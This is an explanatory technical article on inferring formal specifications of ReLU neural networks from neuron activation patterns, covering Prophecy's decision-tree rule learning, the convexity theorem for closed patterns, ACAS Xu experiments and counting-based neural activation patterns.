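# Learning Formal Specifications of Neural Networks from the States of Their Neurons

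## What a specification over neurons says

A formal specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system should do. Engineers who build safety-critical software usually start with one and can then try to prove that the finished program meets it. Training a neural network instead adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, and nobody has to write down the rule that the examples illustrate. Since 2019, researchers have tried to recover specifications from trained networks. They run a network on many inputs, record the states of its internal units (its neurons), and look for conditions on those units that guarantee a particular output. Such a condition, together with the output it guarantees, is a partial specification of the network. If the network is small enough, a computer can sometimes prove that the specification holds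 for every possible input.

### Why trained networks lack a specification

A specification of a network is usually a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output, as in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026). The network meets the specification if every input that satisfies the input condition yields an output that satisfies the output condition. For some tasks, such a pair is easy to write. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, considers a network that should compute the maximum of its inputs. The output must equal one of the inputs, and no input may exceed it. If the network should sort a list, its outputs must be in ascending order and be a rearrangement of its inputs.

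Unlike sorting a list, the tasks people train neural networks for can't be specified in a sentence. To specify an animal classifier, one would have to state in terms of pixel values when a picture shows a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) argues more generally that writing a proper specification over inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the task. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) accepts that learned models are "inherently unspecifiable" if the specification must be complete, and recommends partial specifications, which give conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

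The partial specification that researchers check most often is local robustness, which requires every image that differs from a labelled image by at most a small amount in each pixel to get the same label. This is precise but covers very little. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that no one has a mathematical definition of the set of valid inputs, such as all photographs of dogs, so specifications fall back on small regions around the training examples. Geng and colleagues reported that on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, such regions contain 0% of the test images. This is because a slightly altered image that fools the network can lie much closer to a training image than a new test image does, so a region that contains no errors must be too small to include the test image.

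Software engineers had already faced a similar problem with programs that had no written contract. Ernst and colleagues developed the idea of inferring a contract by observing how the program behaves and generalising the observations into an assertion. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to neural networks. It compares the set of neurons active on an input to the path a program takes through its branches. Different paths give different behaviour, so a condition that picks out a path is a natural place to look for a rule about the result.

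### A network small enough to check by hand

Each neuron in a feed-forward network computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the result. The usual activation function in this research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is *on* for a given input if its output is above 0 and *off* if its output is 0. Because ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, the network is piecewise linear, and its slope can change only where some neuron switches between on and off.

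Gopinath and colleagues explain their method on a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. All biases are 0. Its neurons compute

- N₁₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- N₁₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- N₂₁ = ReLU(0.5·N₁₁ − 0.2·N₁₂)
- N₂₂ = ReLU(−0.5·N₁₁ + 0.1·N₁₂)

and its outputs are y₁ = N₂₁ − N₂₂ and y₂ = −N₂₁ + N₂₂. The network predicts class 1 if y₁ is larger than y₂, and class 2 if y₂ is larger.

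For the input (1, −1), the first layer computes N₁₁ = ReLU(1 + 1) = 2 and N₁₂ = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, so N₁₁ is on and N₁₂ is off. The second layer computes N₂₁ = ReLU(0.5·2 − 0.2·0) = 1 and N₂₂ = ReLU(−0.5·2 + 0.1·0) = ReLU(−1) = 0. The outputs are y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1, so the network predicts class 1. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

| Input | N₁₁ | N₁₂ | N₂₁ | N₂₂ | (y₁, y₂) | Prediction |
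|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, −1) | class 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | (0.3, −0.3) | class 1 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.2) | class 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1) | class 2 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | tie |
| (−2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | tie |

### Patterns, postconditions and the contract

A *neuron predicate* is a true-or-false condition on one neuron, such as "N₁₁ is on". A *pattern* joins several neuron predicates by "and". It need not mention every neuron, and the neurons it leaves out may take any value. For on and off states, a pattern σ is the condition

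σ(X): N(X) > 0 for every neuron N that σ marks on, and N(X) = 0 for every neuron N that σ marks off,

where X is the input and N(X) is the value of neuron N on that input. In 2019 on and off were the only states allowed. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, the paper on the current version of the tool, also admit numerical thresholds, so that a neuron predicate may read "the value is at most 5.02".

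The *postcondition* P is the statement about the network's output that the pattern should imply. For the small network, take P to be y₁ > y₂, or "the predicted class is 1". Pattern and postcondition together form a contract:

for all X: σ(X) ⇒ P(F(X)),

where F(X) is the network's output on X. "For all" covers every possible pair of real numbers, including pairs that resemble nothing in any dataset.

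Under the pattern "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off", N₁₂ is 0, so N₂₁ receives 0.5·N₁₁, which is positive, and N₂₂ receives −0.5·N₁₁, which is negative. N₂₁ is therefore on, N₂₂ is off, and the outputs are y₁ = 0.5·N₁₁ and y₂ = −0.5·N₁₁. Since y₁ is always larger, the contract holds. Both conditions are necessary, because the input (4, 3) has N₁₁ on but falls in class 2, and the input (−2, 1) has N₁₂ off but produces a tie. A pattern is *minimal* if removing any of its conditions would break the contract. Gopinath and colleagues look for minimal patterns because every superfluous condition excludes inputs unnecessarily.

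A pattern's *support* is the probability that an input satisfies it, under a given distribution of inputs. In practice, researchers count the matching inputs in a dataset. Support matters because a contract is trivially true if no input satisfies its pattern. In the small network, N₂₁ is on only if 0.5·N₁₁ exceeds 0.2·N₁₂, and N₂₂ is on only if 0.1·N₁₂ exceeds 0.5·N₁₁. No input can meet both conditions, so the pattern "N₂₁ on, N₂₂ on" implies class 1, class 2 and any other property of the output.

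A contract of this kind describes what the network does, which may be wrong. Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a handwritten 1 that their network classified as a 2, extracted a pattern from it, and computed a box of inputs inside the corresponding region. The box contained many more images that the network misclassified in the same way. "This pattern implies the prediction 2" accurately described the network's behavior there, even though the digits were 1s. Someone has to determine by other means whether a learned specification is also desirable.

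A pattern and postcondition inferred from data form a learned rule that is still unproven. To prove it, researchers use a *solver*, a program that searches for a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies the pattern but whose output violates the postcondition. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes verification in general as the same kind of search, for an input that meets the precondition and leads to an unsafe output. The solver finds a counterexample, proves that there is none, or runs out of time. The 2019 experiments used Reluplex, a solver that Katz, Barrett and colleagues built for ReLU networks (*Reluplex*, 2017). The current tool uses Marabou, which began as a re-implementation of Reluplex, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

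The search is hard because each ReLU neuron may be on or off. In the worst case, a naive solver splits a network with n such neurons into 2ⁿ separate linear problems, and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex have 300 neurons each. They argued that the problem is NP-complete and therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) contains a proof that the problem is also hard for ReLU networks only four neurons wide.

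The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty lies in guessing whether each ReLU neuron is on or off. Once those states are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program (a set of linear equations and inequalities), which computers can solve in polynomial time. A pattern fixes some of the states in advance.

### Input properties and the convexity theorem

The pattern "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" is equivalent to a condition on the inputs. N₁₁ is on exactly when x₁ − x₂ > 0, and N₁₂ is off exactly when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. With x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical, the inputs that satisfy both inequalities lie below the line x₂ = x₁ and on or below the line x₂ = −x₁. They fill a quarter of the plane, a wedge around the negative x₂ axis with its tip at the origin. The network predicts class 1 for every input in this wedge.

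Could one do this for any pattern? Only if the pattern leaves no loose ends upstream. Gopinath and colleagues call a pattern closed if, for each neuron it mentions, it also fixes the state of every neuron that feeds into it, directly or through intermediate layers. A closed pattern that implies the postcondition is an *input property*. Their theorem about closed patterns is that the set of inputs satisfying one is convex, which means that the straight line between any two inputs in the set never leaves it. More exactly, the set consists of the inputs X with

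W·X + b > 0 for each neuron marked on, and W·X + b ≤ 0 for each neuron marked off,

where each neuron has its own constants W and b, computed from the network's weights and biases.

The proof is by induction on the layers. A first-layer neuron applies ReLU to a linear function of the input by definition. For a neuron N in a later layer, suppose that on all inputs satisfying the pattern, each neuron feeding N is the ReLU of some linear function of the input. Because the pattern is closed, it fixes the state of each of these neurons. A neuron that is off outputs 0, and one that is on outputs its linear function unchanged. The weighted sum that enters N is therefore also linear in the input, and the pattern's condition on N becomes a single linear inequality. The inputs that satisfy one such inequality form a half-space, which is convex. The inputs that satisfy the whole pattern are the intersection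 of these half-spaces, so they also form a convex set.

The small network shows why the upstream states matter. Under "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off", the sum entering N₂₁ is 0.5·(x₁ − x₂). Under "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ on", it is 0.5·(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2·(x₁ + x₂), or 0.3·x₁ − 0.7·x₂. Both formulas are linear, but because they differ, this substitution doesn't give a single inequality in x₁ and x₂ when a pattern includes N₂₁ and leaves N₁₂ free.

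Other papers derive the same geometry for purposes other than specification. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) gives its own proof by induction. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) considers patterns that fix the state of every hidden neuron. The inputs that match such a full pattern form a convex polyhedron with one inequality per neuron, and the network is linear inside it. Full patterns divide the input space into pieces that do not overlap, some of which may be empty, as *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes. Of the sixteen full patterns for the small network, only six match any inputs: two for class 1, two for class 2 and two for ties. All six regions are wedges with their tips at the origin because the network has no biases, a case that *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern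 varieties* (2026) covers in general.

The theorem also guarantees that input properties exist. For any input whose output satisfies the postcondition P, fixing every neuron in the state it takes on that input defines a region where the network is one linear function, F(X) = W·X + b. If P is convex, as it is for "class 1 has the highest score", then adding the condition P(W·X + b) to the region gives a convex input property that implies P. A single example is therefore enough to get a correct rule, though the rule may cover little besides that example.

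### Layer properties

A *layer property* is a pattern over the neurons of one hidden layer that implies the postcondition, with no conditions on earlier layers. In the small network, "N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off" is a layer property for class 1, because if N₂₁ is positive and N₂₂ is 0, then y₁ = N₂₁ is positive and y₂ = −N₂₁ is negative.

We can find which inputs this covers by adding back every possible combination of the missing upstream states. The first layer has two neurons, so it has four combinations of states.

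- With N₁₁ on and N₁₂ off, N₂₁ is always on and N₂₂ always off. This is the quarter-plane wedge again.
- With both on, N₂₁ is on when 0.3·x₁ − 0.7·x₂ > 0, and N₂₂ is then off. This is a second wedge, next to the first, and it contains the input (1, 0).
- With N₁₁ off, whatever the state of N₁₂, N₂₁ cannot be on, because its only positive contribution comes from N₁₁. The last two combinations have no inputs.

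Each combination together with the layer property is a closed pattern, so by the theorem its region is convex. Every input that satisfies the layer property has some combination of upstream states, so it falls in one of these regions. This is the full argument for Gopinath and colleagues' general statement that a layer property is convex in the space of values at its own layer and is a union of convex regions in the input space, one for each way of fixing the upstream neurons.

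The union need not be convex. For class 1, the two wedges join into one larger convex wedge, but the pattern "N₂₁ off, N₂₂ off", with the postcondition that the outputs tie at 0, is a valid layer property whose region is not convex. The inputs (2, 1) and (−2, 1) both satisfy the pattern, but at their midpoint, (0, 1), N₂₂ is on and the network predicts class 2.

The number of pieces grows quickly. If k neurons feed into the chosen layer, there are 2ᵏ combinations to consider. In a network with ten neurons per layer, sixty hidden neurons feed into the seventh layer, which makes more than 10¹⁸ combinations. Many may be empty, but the rest are still too many to list.

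### What each kind of property covers

An input property describes its inputs exactly with a finite list of linear inequalities, which standard linear-programming software can handle. The drawback is lower support, because each upstream neuron adds a condition that can exclude inputs that would have had the same output. A layer property drops those conditions, so it also includes inputs that reach the same internal state in different ways. In the small network, if inputs are drawn uniformly from a disc centered at the origin, the input property "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" has a support of 25%, and the layer property "N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off" has a support of about 44%.

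On trained networks the gap can be much wider. Gopinath and colleagues list 22 input properties for an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of ten neurons, and half of them cover fewer than 20 of the 60,000 training images. One property for the digit 9 fixes all hundred neurons and covers a single image. The input properties with high support constrain only the early layers. For example, one for the digit 6 fixes the first layer and one neuron of the second, and covers 3,904 images. For the same digit, a layer property that constrains six neurons in the seventh layer covers 5,145. Two of the eight layer properties they list have reported supports near 19,000 and 20,000 for a single digit, which is hard to believe because the training set averages 6,000 images per digit. The other six have supports between 3,075 and 5,333. Both lists are examples of what the method produced, and they cover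 different digits and layers, so they illustrate the trade-off but can't be used to measure it.

The clearest example is a single pattern in the fifth layer of one of the collision-avoidance networks. The pattern, for the advisory "clear of conflict", covered about 109,000 of 384,221 inputs. When the researchers broke it up into input properties, 5,532 of the covered inputs yielded 3,600 properties, or about one for every 1.5 inputs. Describing the pattern by input regions was therefore possible in principle, but the description was barely shorter than a list of the inputs.

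However, support alone is a poor guide to choosing a layer. Very close to the output, a layer property can cover every input with the desired output, a case Gopinath and colleagues regard as uninteresting. In the small network, for example, the second layer feeds straight into the outputs, and "N₂₁ on" holds for exactly the inputs in class 1, so the rule adds almost nothing to reading off the prediction. In the first hidden layer, every layer property is already an input property because no hidden neuron lies upstream. The layer therefore has to be somewhere in between, but the theory doesn't determine which one. Gopinath and colleagues leave the choice to the user of their 2025 tool, who typically picks one of the fully connected layers close to the output.

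## Learning rules from activations with decision trees

Even a single layer has an enormous number of possible patterns. In a layer of 50 neurons, a pattern can mark each neuron as on or off, or leave it out, which gives 3⁵⁰ patterns, or more than 10²³. To find candidates, Gopinath and colleagues therefore run the network on many inputs and train a decision tree to predict the output from the layer's neurons. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. An input starts at the top (the root), follows one branch after each answer, and ends at a leaf, which gives a prediction. If each question is about one neuron, the answers along a path from root to leaf form a pattern.

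Their 2019 paper also describes a method that starts from a single input and drops conditions as long as a solver can still prove the contract. That method takes a lot of computation because it calls the solver at every step, whereas tree learning needs a solver only once the rules are finished.

### From activations to ranked rules

The tool, Prophecy, follows the same steps in its 2019 and 2025 versions.

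1. The user chooses a postcondition, such as "the predicted class is 5", and a hidden layer.
2. Prophecy runs the network on every input in a dataset and records the state or value of each neuron in that layer.
3. It labels each input by checking the postcondition on the network's output.
4. It trains a decision tree to predict these labels from the recorded activations.
5. It reads each path from the root to a leaf as a pattern, joining the answers by "and". The leaf's label supplies the postcondition.
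6. It discards every path that ends in an impure leaf, meaning a leaf that contains inputs with different labels.
7. It sorts the remaining rules by support.

Users of the 2019 prototype had to call the solver themselves and edit the code to change the postcondition. Gopinath and colleagues explain that the 2025 version runs from the command line and trains its decision trees with scikit-learn, a standard Python library.

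Step 6 removes the rule for any leaf that contains an input with the wrong label, because that input is a counterexample and the rule could never be proved. The remaining rules therefore have 100% precision on the training inputs, but this doesn't show that they hold for other inputs.

### Five inputs worked through

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate the procedure on the small network from the previous section, using five inputs, the first hidden layer and the postcondition y₁ > y₂ (class 1).

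| Input | N₁₁ | N₁₂ | States | y₁ > y₂? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | on, off | true |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | on, on | true |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | off, on | false |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | on, on | false |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | on, off | true |

Suppose that the tree first splits on whether N₁₁ is on. Only (0, 1) takes the "off" branch, which therefore ends in a pure leaf labelled false. The tree then splits the other four inputs on whether N₁₂ is on. It is off for (0, −1) and (1, −1), which are both in class 1, so "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" is a pure pattern with a support of two. N₁₂ is on for (1, 0) and (4, 3), but only one of them is in class 1, and the tree can't separate them because both neurons are on for both inputs. Prophecy discards "on, on" and keeps "on, off", which is the pattern the 2019 paper reports and which the previous section showed to be correct for every input.

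No rule covers the input (1, 0), even though the network puts it in class 1. A learned set of rules can therefore be perfectly precise on its training data without covering all of it.

### How a tree picks its splits

Why should the tree ask about N₁₁ first? Tree learners work from the root downward. At each node they score every available question by how well it separates the labels, keep the best one, and repeat the process in each branch. The 2019 paper mentions only "information-theoretic measures" for the scoring. The default in scikit-learn is Gini impurity,

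G = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the share of inputs at a node that have label k. G is 0 if all the labels agree and 0.5 for an even mix of two labels. The score of a question is the average G of its two branches, weighted by the number of inputs in each, and lower is better.

Splitting the five inputs by N₁₁ puts three true inputs and one false one in the "on" branch, where G = 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. The "off" branch has G = 0, so the weighted average is 4/5 · 0.375 = 0.30. Splitting by N₁₂ puts one true input and two false ones in the "on" branch, where G is about 0.44, and two true inputs in the "off" branch, where G is 0. The weighted average is 3/5 · 0.44, or about 0.27. This is lower, so the tree uses N₁₂. Entropy, the other common measure, gives the same choice.

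A standard learner would therefore split on N₁₂ first, find that both inputs with N₁₂ off are in class 1, and stop there with the rule "N₁₂ off implies class 1". This rule fits all five inputs and is shorter than the published one, but it is false because at (−1, 0) both first-layer neurons are off and the outputs tie at 0.

If we add (−1, 0) to the data as a sixth input labelled false, the scores become 0.25 for N₁₁ and 0.44 for N₁₂. The learner now splits on N₁₁ first and finds the correct rule. Gopinath and colleagues suggest this kind of repair as one option, adding the counterexample a solver finds to the dataset and retraining the tree, but they warn that it may take too many solver calls.

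Both trees fit the original five inputs, so those inputs give no reason to prefer the correct one. The same problem occurs in real layers, where many neurons carry overlapping information and several questions may score almost equally well. The learner never revises an earlier choice, so a small difference at the root can change every rule below it. If two questions tie exactly, scikit-learn picks one at random. Prophecy has a setting that fixes the random numbers, which lets users reproduce their rules but doesn't make those rules more likely to be right.

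The shape of the tree also restricts which rules can be extracted from it. Every rule contains the question at the root, even if that question was useful mainly for separating other classes. Since an input can follow only one path, two rules from the same tree never overlap, although correct patterns in a network often do.

Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) reimplemented a version of the method in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* and measured how much its rules depend on the training data. They used five versions of a network that classifies images of lymphoma tissue, each trained on a different part of the data, and learned new rules for each version. On average, the best rule for each feature covered 66% to 90% of the relevant training images, depending on the version. The network also differed between versions, so not all of this variation can come from the tree learner.

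No input satisfies two rules from the same tree, so if we join several rules that share a postcondition by "or", the recall of the combination is the sum of their recalls. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem. On an MNIST network, joining the ten rules with the highest recall raised average training recall from 58% to 87%, but the average number of conditions rose from about 20 for the best single rules to nearly 200 for the combinations. Adding rules until training recall passed 95% brought the average to about 780 conditions. Ranking by support finds the few rules that cover many inputs, but covering most of a class takes a much longer specification.

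### Choosing the postcondition

Gopinath and colleagues' 2025 tool, Prophecy, offers four kinds of postcondition, the simplest of which is the predicted class. For this postcondition, Prophecy labels each input with the class the network predicts, so it needs no human labels. It then gets the rules for all classes from a single tree, instead of training a separate tree for each digit to answer a question such as "is it a 5?"

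Another option is correctness, meaning whether the prediction matches the true label. The resulting rules separate inputs that the network handles correctly from those it doesn't, and engineers can use them to monitor a network in operation. For each new input, Prophecy counts how many rules for correct behavior and how many for incorrect behavior the input satisfies across the layers. It reports the behavior with the higher count, or "uncertain" if there is a tie. Searching through a long list of rules is slow, so the 2025 version can keep the tree and follow only the path that applies to the input. This cut the running time by about 70% on average for image networks.

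Users can also require both a given class and a correct prediction. Prophecy then puts all misclassified inputs under one separate label. This suits people who want a rule for how the network recognises a 2, because a 1 that the network mistakes for a 2 no longer counts as an example. A solver can't directly check rules learned with either option that involves correctness, because nobody knows the true label of every possible input.

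The fourth kind is any property that the user evaluates outside the tool. Prophecy needs only a list of labels, so this works for networks that output a quantity instead of a class. For a network that estimates the noise of an airfoil, Gopinath and colleagues labelled each input by whether the estimate differed from the measured value by no more than 0.192, the network's average error on its training data.

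In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues did the same for a Boeing research network that uses a photograph of the runway to estimate an airplane's distance from the center line and its angle to that line. Their postconditions required a distance error of at most 1 meter, an angle error of at most 5 degrees, or both. From 13,885 images, they learned 396 patterns for acceptable estimates and 418 for unacceptable ones, each covering at least ten images. One pattern is that the distance is correct to within 1 meter if five particular neurons in a layer of 100 are off; 1,792 images satisfied it.

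They also wanted rules for a safety property, which required the estimated distance to be at most 10 meters and the angle at most 90 degrees. They couldn't learn any, because the network's code keeps its outputs within those limits, so every image satisfied the property and the tree had no second class to separate. Tree learning needs examples that violate a property as well as examples that satisfy it, which is a problem for the properties that engineers most want a network never to violate.

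A single tree also assigns each input only one label. In their 2025 replication, Formica and colleagues used features such as "contains a straight line", which they assigned to the digits 1, 4 and 7. An image of a 1 then has two features, "digit 1" and "line", so they trained a separate tree for each feature.

### On/off states or thresholds

In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used only on/off states because they are easy to compute and have a simple mathematical form. But these states don't show how strongly a neuron is active. In the five-input example, (1, 0) and (4, 3) have the same states, although N₁₂ is 1 for (1, 0) and 7 for (4, 3).

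A tree with numerical thresholds can separate them, for example by testing whether N₁₂ is at most 4, halfway between 1 and 7. The rule "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ at most 4" then covers all three inputs in class 1 and neither of the others, so (1, 0) now has a rule. But the rule is false, because the input (2, 1) gives N₁₁ = 1 and N₁₂ = 3, which matches the pattern, and yet the outputs tie.

The network predicts class 1 exactly when N₁₁ > 0.4·N₁₂. On a plot of the two neurons' values, this boundary is a slanted line, but a pattern made of separate thresholds can only mark out a rectangle. Some rectangles lie entirely on the correct side, such as "N₁₁ above 0.5, N₁₂ at most 1", but the data contain no input that would make the learner set the limit on N₁₂ at 1 instead of 4. Patterns that compare weighted sums of neurons could follow the line exactly, but the 2019 paper left these to future work, and the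 2025 tool still compares each neuron with a constant.

Thresholds also weaken the filter for impure leaves. With on/off states, two inputs that switch on the same neurons always reach the same leaf, so that leaf is impure if their labels differ. With thresholds, the learner can nearly always find some small numerical difference between the inputs and keep splitting. In Formica and colleagues' 2026 experiments, every leaf was pure, so the filter discarded nothing. A leaf with a single input is also pure, so support becomes the main protection against rules that fit only a quirk of the data.

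Thresholds can also make the rules longer. An on/off tree tests each neuron at most once on a path, because a second test would give the same result, so a rule can't have more conditions than the layer has neurons. A threshold tree can test the same neuron again with a different threshold. The 2025 replication used thresholds, and its best rule for the digit 1 requires one neuron to be above 4.34 and, at the end of the list, above 5.34, which makes the earlier condition redundant. The best MNIST rules in that study had between 10 and 52 conditions, with an average of 23.4.

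On/off states are therefore a reasonable choice for a ReLU network if the aim is a simple pattern that a solver can handle. Thresholds are better if on/off patterns cover too few inputs.

### Choosing the layer

The user chooses the layer, and a rule learned too close to the output can do little more than check which score is highest. This happens in the MNIST example in the 2025 tool paper by Gopinath and colleagues, where the network's last layer has ten neurons, one per digit. The rule for the digit 5, which has a support of 4,332 training images, requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits on the other nine neurons. Eight of those limits are below 2,202.6.

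In the 2025 replication, Formica and colleagues used the data to choose the layer instead. They recorded their main MNIST network at three points and, for each digit, kept the rule with the highest training recall. For six of the ten digits, that rule used the ten scores that the network converts into its final probabilities, and its first condition required the digit's own score to exceed a threshold. Choosing by recall therefore favors the layer where rules are least informative, although the rules kept for 0, 6, 7 and 9 came from the larger dense layer before it.

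An early layer can be the better choice for speed. Gopinath and colleagues tested this in 2019 on a larger MNIST network with eight hidden layers. If an input satisfied a rule partway through, they returned the rule's prediction and skipped the remaining layers. They took the rules from the first pooling layer, which has 4,608 neurons, and kept those that were correct for at least 98% of the matching images in a validation set. This cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. Rules from the second pooling layer, which is closer to the output, saved less time but also reduced accuracy less.

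Users don't have to choose one layer in advance. Kadron and colleagues learned patterns at each of three dense layers in the runway network and also at all three together, so a single rule can combine neurons from different layers.

### Results on an aircraft collision-avoidance network

The collision-avoidance networks from the previous section belong to ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. The system uses 45 networks, and Gopinath and colleagues ran their largest learning experiment of 2019 on one of them. That network takes measurements such as the distance to an intruding aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. It has 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each.

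The researchers recorded the neurons' on/off states for 384,221 inputs and used the predicted advisory as the postcondition. Learning took about 45 seconds per layer, or 4.5 minutes in total, and produced nearly 45,000 patterns. The paper reports 25 layer patterns, but that is the number of rows in its results table, one for each combination of five layers and five advisories. Each row covers between 734 and 3,923 patterns.

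Most of these patterns cover very few inputs. At layer 5, the 776 patterns for "weak left" have a combined support of 3,742, an average of fewer than five inputs each. The "clear of conflict" pattern from the previous section, with a support of 109,417, comes from the same layer. The "clear of conflict" rows show how the patterns vary with depth.

| Layer | Number of patterns | Largest support |
|---|---|---|
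| 1 | 2,937 | 32,384 |
| 2 | 1,924 | 51,709 |
| 3 | 3,923 | 26,134 |
| 4 | 1,554 | 25,489 |
| 5 | 834 | 109,147 |

The last figure differs from the 109,417 in the paper's text, probably because someone swapped two digits. The same row has a more serious error. It gives the 834 patterns a combined support of 2,237,734, which is almost six times the size of the dataset and can't be right for patterns that don't overlap. The figures for single patterns are more believable, but the table still warrants some caution.

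Layer 5 has the fewest patterns and by far the largest single pattern, which fits the idea that later layers group together inputs that the network treats alike. But support doesn't rise steadily with depth. The largest pattern at layer 2 covers about twice as many inputs as the largest at layer 3 or 4. Trying every layer is therefore a better way to find a high-support rule than relying on depth, and it takes only 45 seconds per layer.

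In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues ran the new tool on a network of the same design. They split the same number of inputs into 288,165 for learning and 96,056 for testing, used thresholds instead of on/off states, and kept only the rule with the highest support for each advisory. They had to supply the labels themselves because this network's preferred advisory is the one with the lowest score, while Prophecy's built-in option uses the highest.

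### Whole-network trees and linear probes

Some researchers convert an entire network into a decision tree that computes the same function. Such a tree covers every input, but it has to reproduce all of the network's behavior, including the parts irrelevant to the property of interest. Prophecy's trees cover one layer and one postcondition, and Gopinath and colleagues argue that this restriction keeps the rules simple. They consider their method closer to probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict something from a layer's activations. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the neurons with a threshold, so it could express the small network's boundary N₁₁ > 0.4·N₁₂ exactly, while a tree would need many rectangles to approximate it. However, a probe usually gives some weight to every neuron in the layer, whereas a path in a tree uses only the neurons tested along it.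 Probes also tend to target human concepts, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, so researchers need a separate experiment to find out whether the network's output depends on what the probe detected. Prophecy's postcondition is normally a statement about the output itself, which a solver can try to prove.

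## Counting activations to get one pattern per class

A decision tree usually divides a class among many rules, most of them about a single layer. Geng and colleagues instead looked for one pattern per class, made up of neurons from every layer. They call this a *neural activation pattern*, or NAP, and find it by counting how often each neuron is on for images of the class. In the version of their paper published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2023, they proved that their network predicts 1 for every possible image that satisfies its NAP for the digit 1. They report that 84% of the test images of 1s satisfy this NAP.

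### Why small neighborhoods miss new images

The paper starts from the problem that local robustness doesn't cover new images. Its neighborhoods contain every image within a distance ε of a known one, where the distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network solvers, the largest ε was 0.05. Geng and colleagues measured the distance between every two MNIST images of the same digit and found that even the closest pairs were much further apart than that. If one person's pen stroke runs slightly to the left of another's, some pixel is white in one image and black in the other, so the distance is close to 1.

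A larger ε wouldn't help in the paper's example. The training image closest to a certain test image of a 1 is 0.53 away from it, but the network classifies an altered copy of that training image, only 0.2 away from the original, as an 8. An error-free neighborhood around the training image must therefore have a radius below 0.2, which is too small to include the test image. A faster solver wouldn't change this, because the misclassified image exists whether or not a solver finds it.

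The 2023 paper calls this approach "data as specification" and compares it to overfitting, since the specification covers only existing examples. It proposes "neural representation as specification" instead. Two images of a 1 can differ a lot in their pixels and still switch mostly the same neurons on and off, so a condition on the neurons may cover both.

I would not count this against local robustness itself, since its main use is to test whether small changes can fool a network, and new test images don't matter for that.

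### The counting rule

To find the NAP for a class, Geng and colleagues take all training images with that label and choose a threshold δ (delta) above 0.5 and up to 1. For each neuron, they compute the share of these images for which it is on. The NAP then includes the neuron

- as "on" if the share is at least δ,
- as "off" if the share is at most 1 − δ,

and leaves it out otherwise. The threshold has to be above 0.5 because a neuron could otherwise qualify as both on and off.

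The paper illustrates the result with a six-neuron network that classifies 20 points in the plane, ten as green and ten as red. The counts below follow from the paper's list of neuron states, and the patterns are for δ = 1.

| Neuron | On for green points | On for red points | Green pattern | Red pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | on | left out |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | left out | on |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | off | off |
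| 4 | 10 | 0 | on | off |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | off | on |
| 6 | 10 | 1 | on | left out |

The paper prints the red pattern with neuron 4 on and neuron 5 off, which must be a mistake, because that pattern fits none of the red points and two of the green ones.

Neuron 3 is off for all 20 points, so it can't help tell the colors apart. A decision tree would never split on it, but the counting rule includes it in both patterns because the rule is applied to each class separately. Nothing in the procedure ensures that red points don't match the green pattern. They don't match here only because neurons 4 and 5, on which the green points agree, happen to behave differently for red points.

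Because counting looks at one class at a time, it needs no violations. It would therefore return a pattern even for the runway safety property for which Kadron and colleagues couldn't learn a rule, although only a solver could show whether the pattern was related to the property.

### Lowering delta makes the pattern stricter

In the red class, neuron 6 is on for only one of the ten points, so at δ = 0.9 the rule includes it as off, and nine red points satisfy the new pattern. At δ = 0.8 the rule also includes neuron 1 as on, because it is on for eight points. The pattern now fixes all six neurons, and only seven red points satisfy it.

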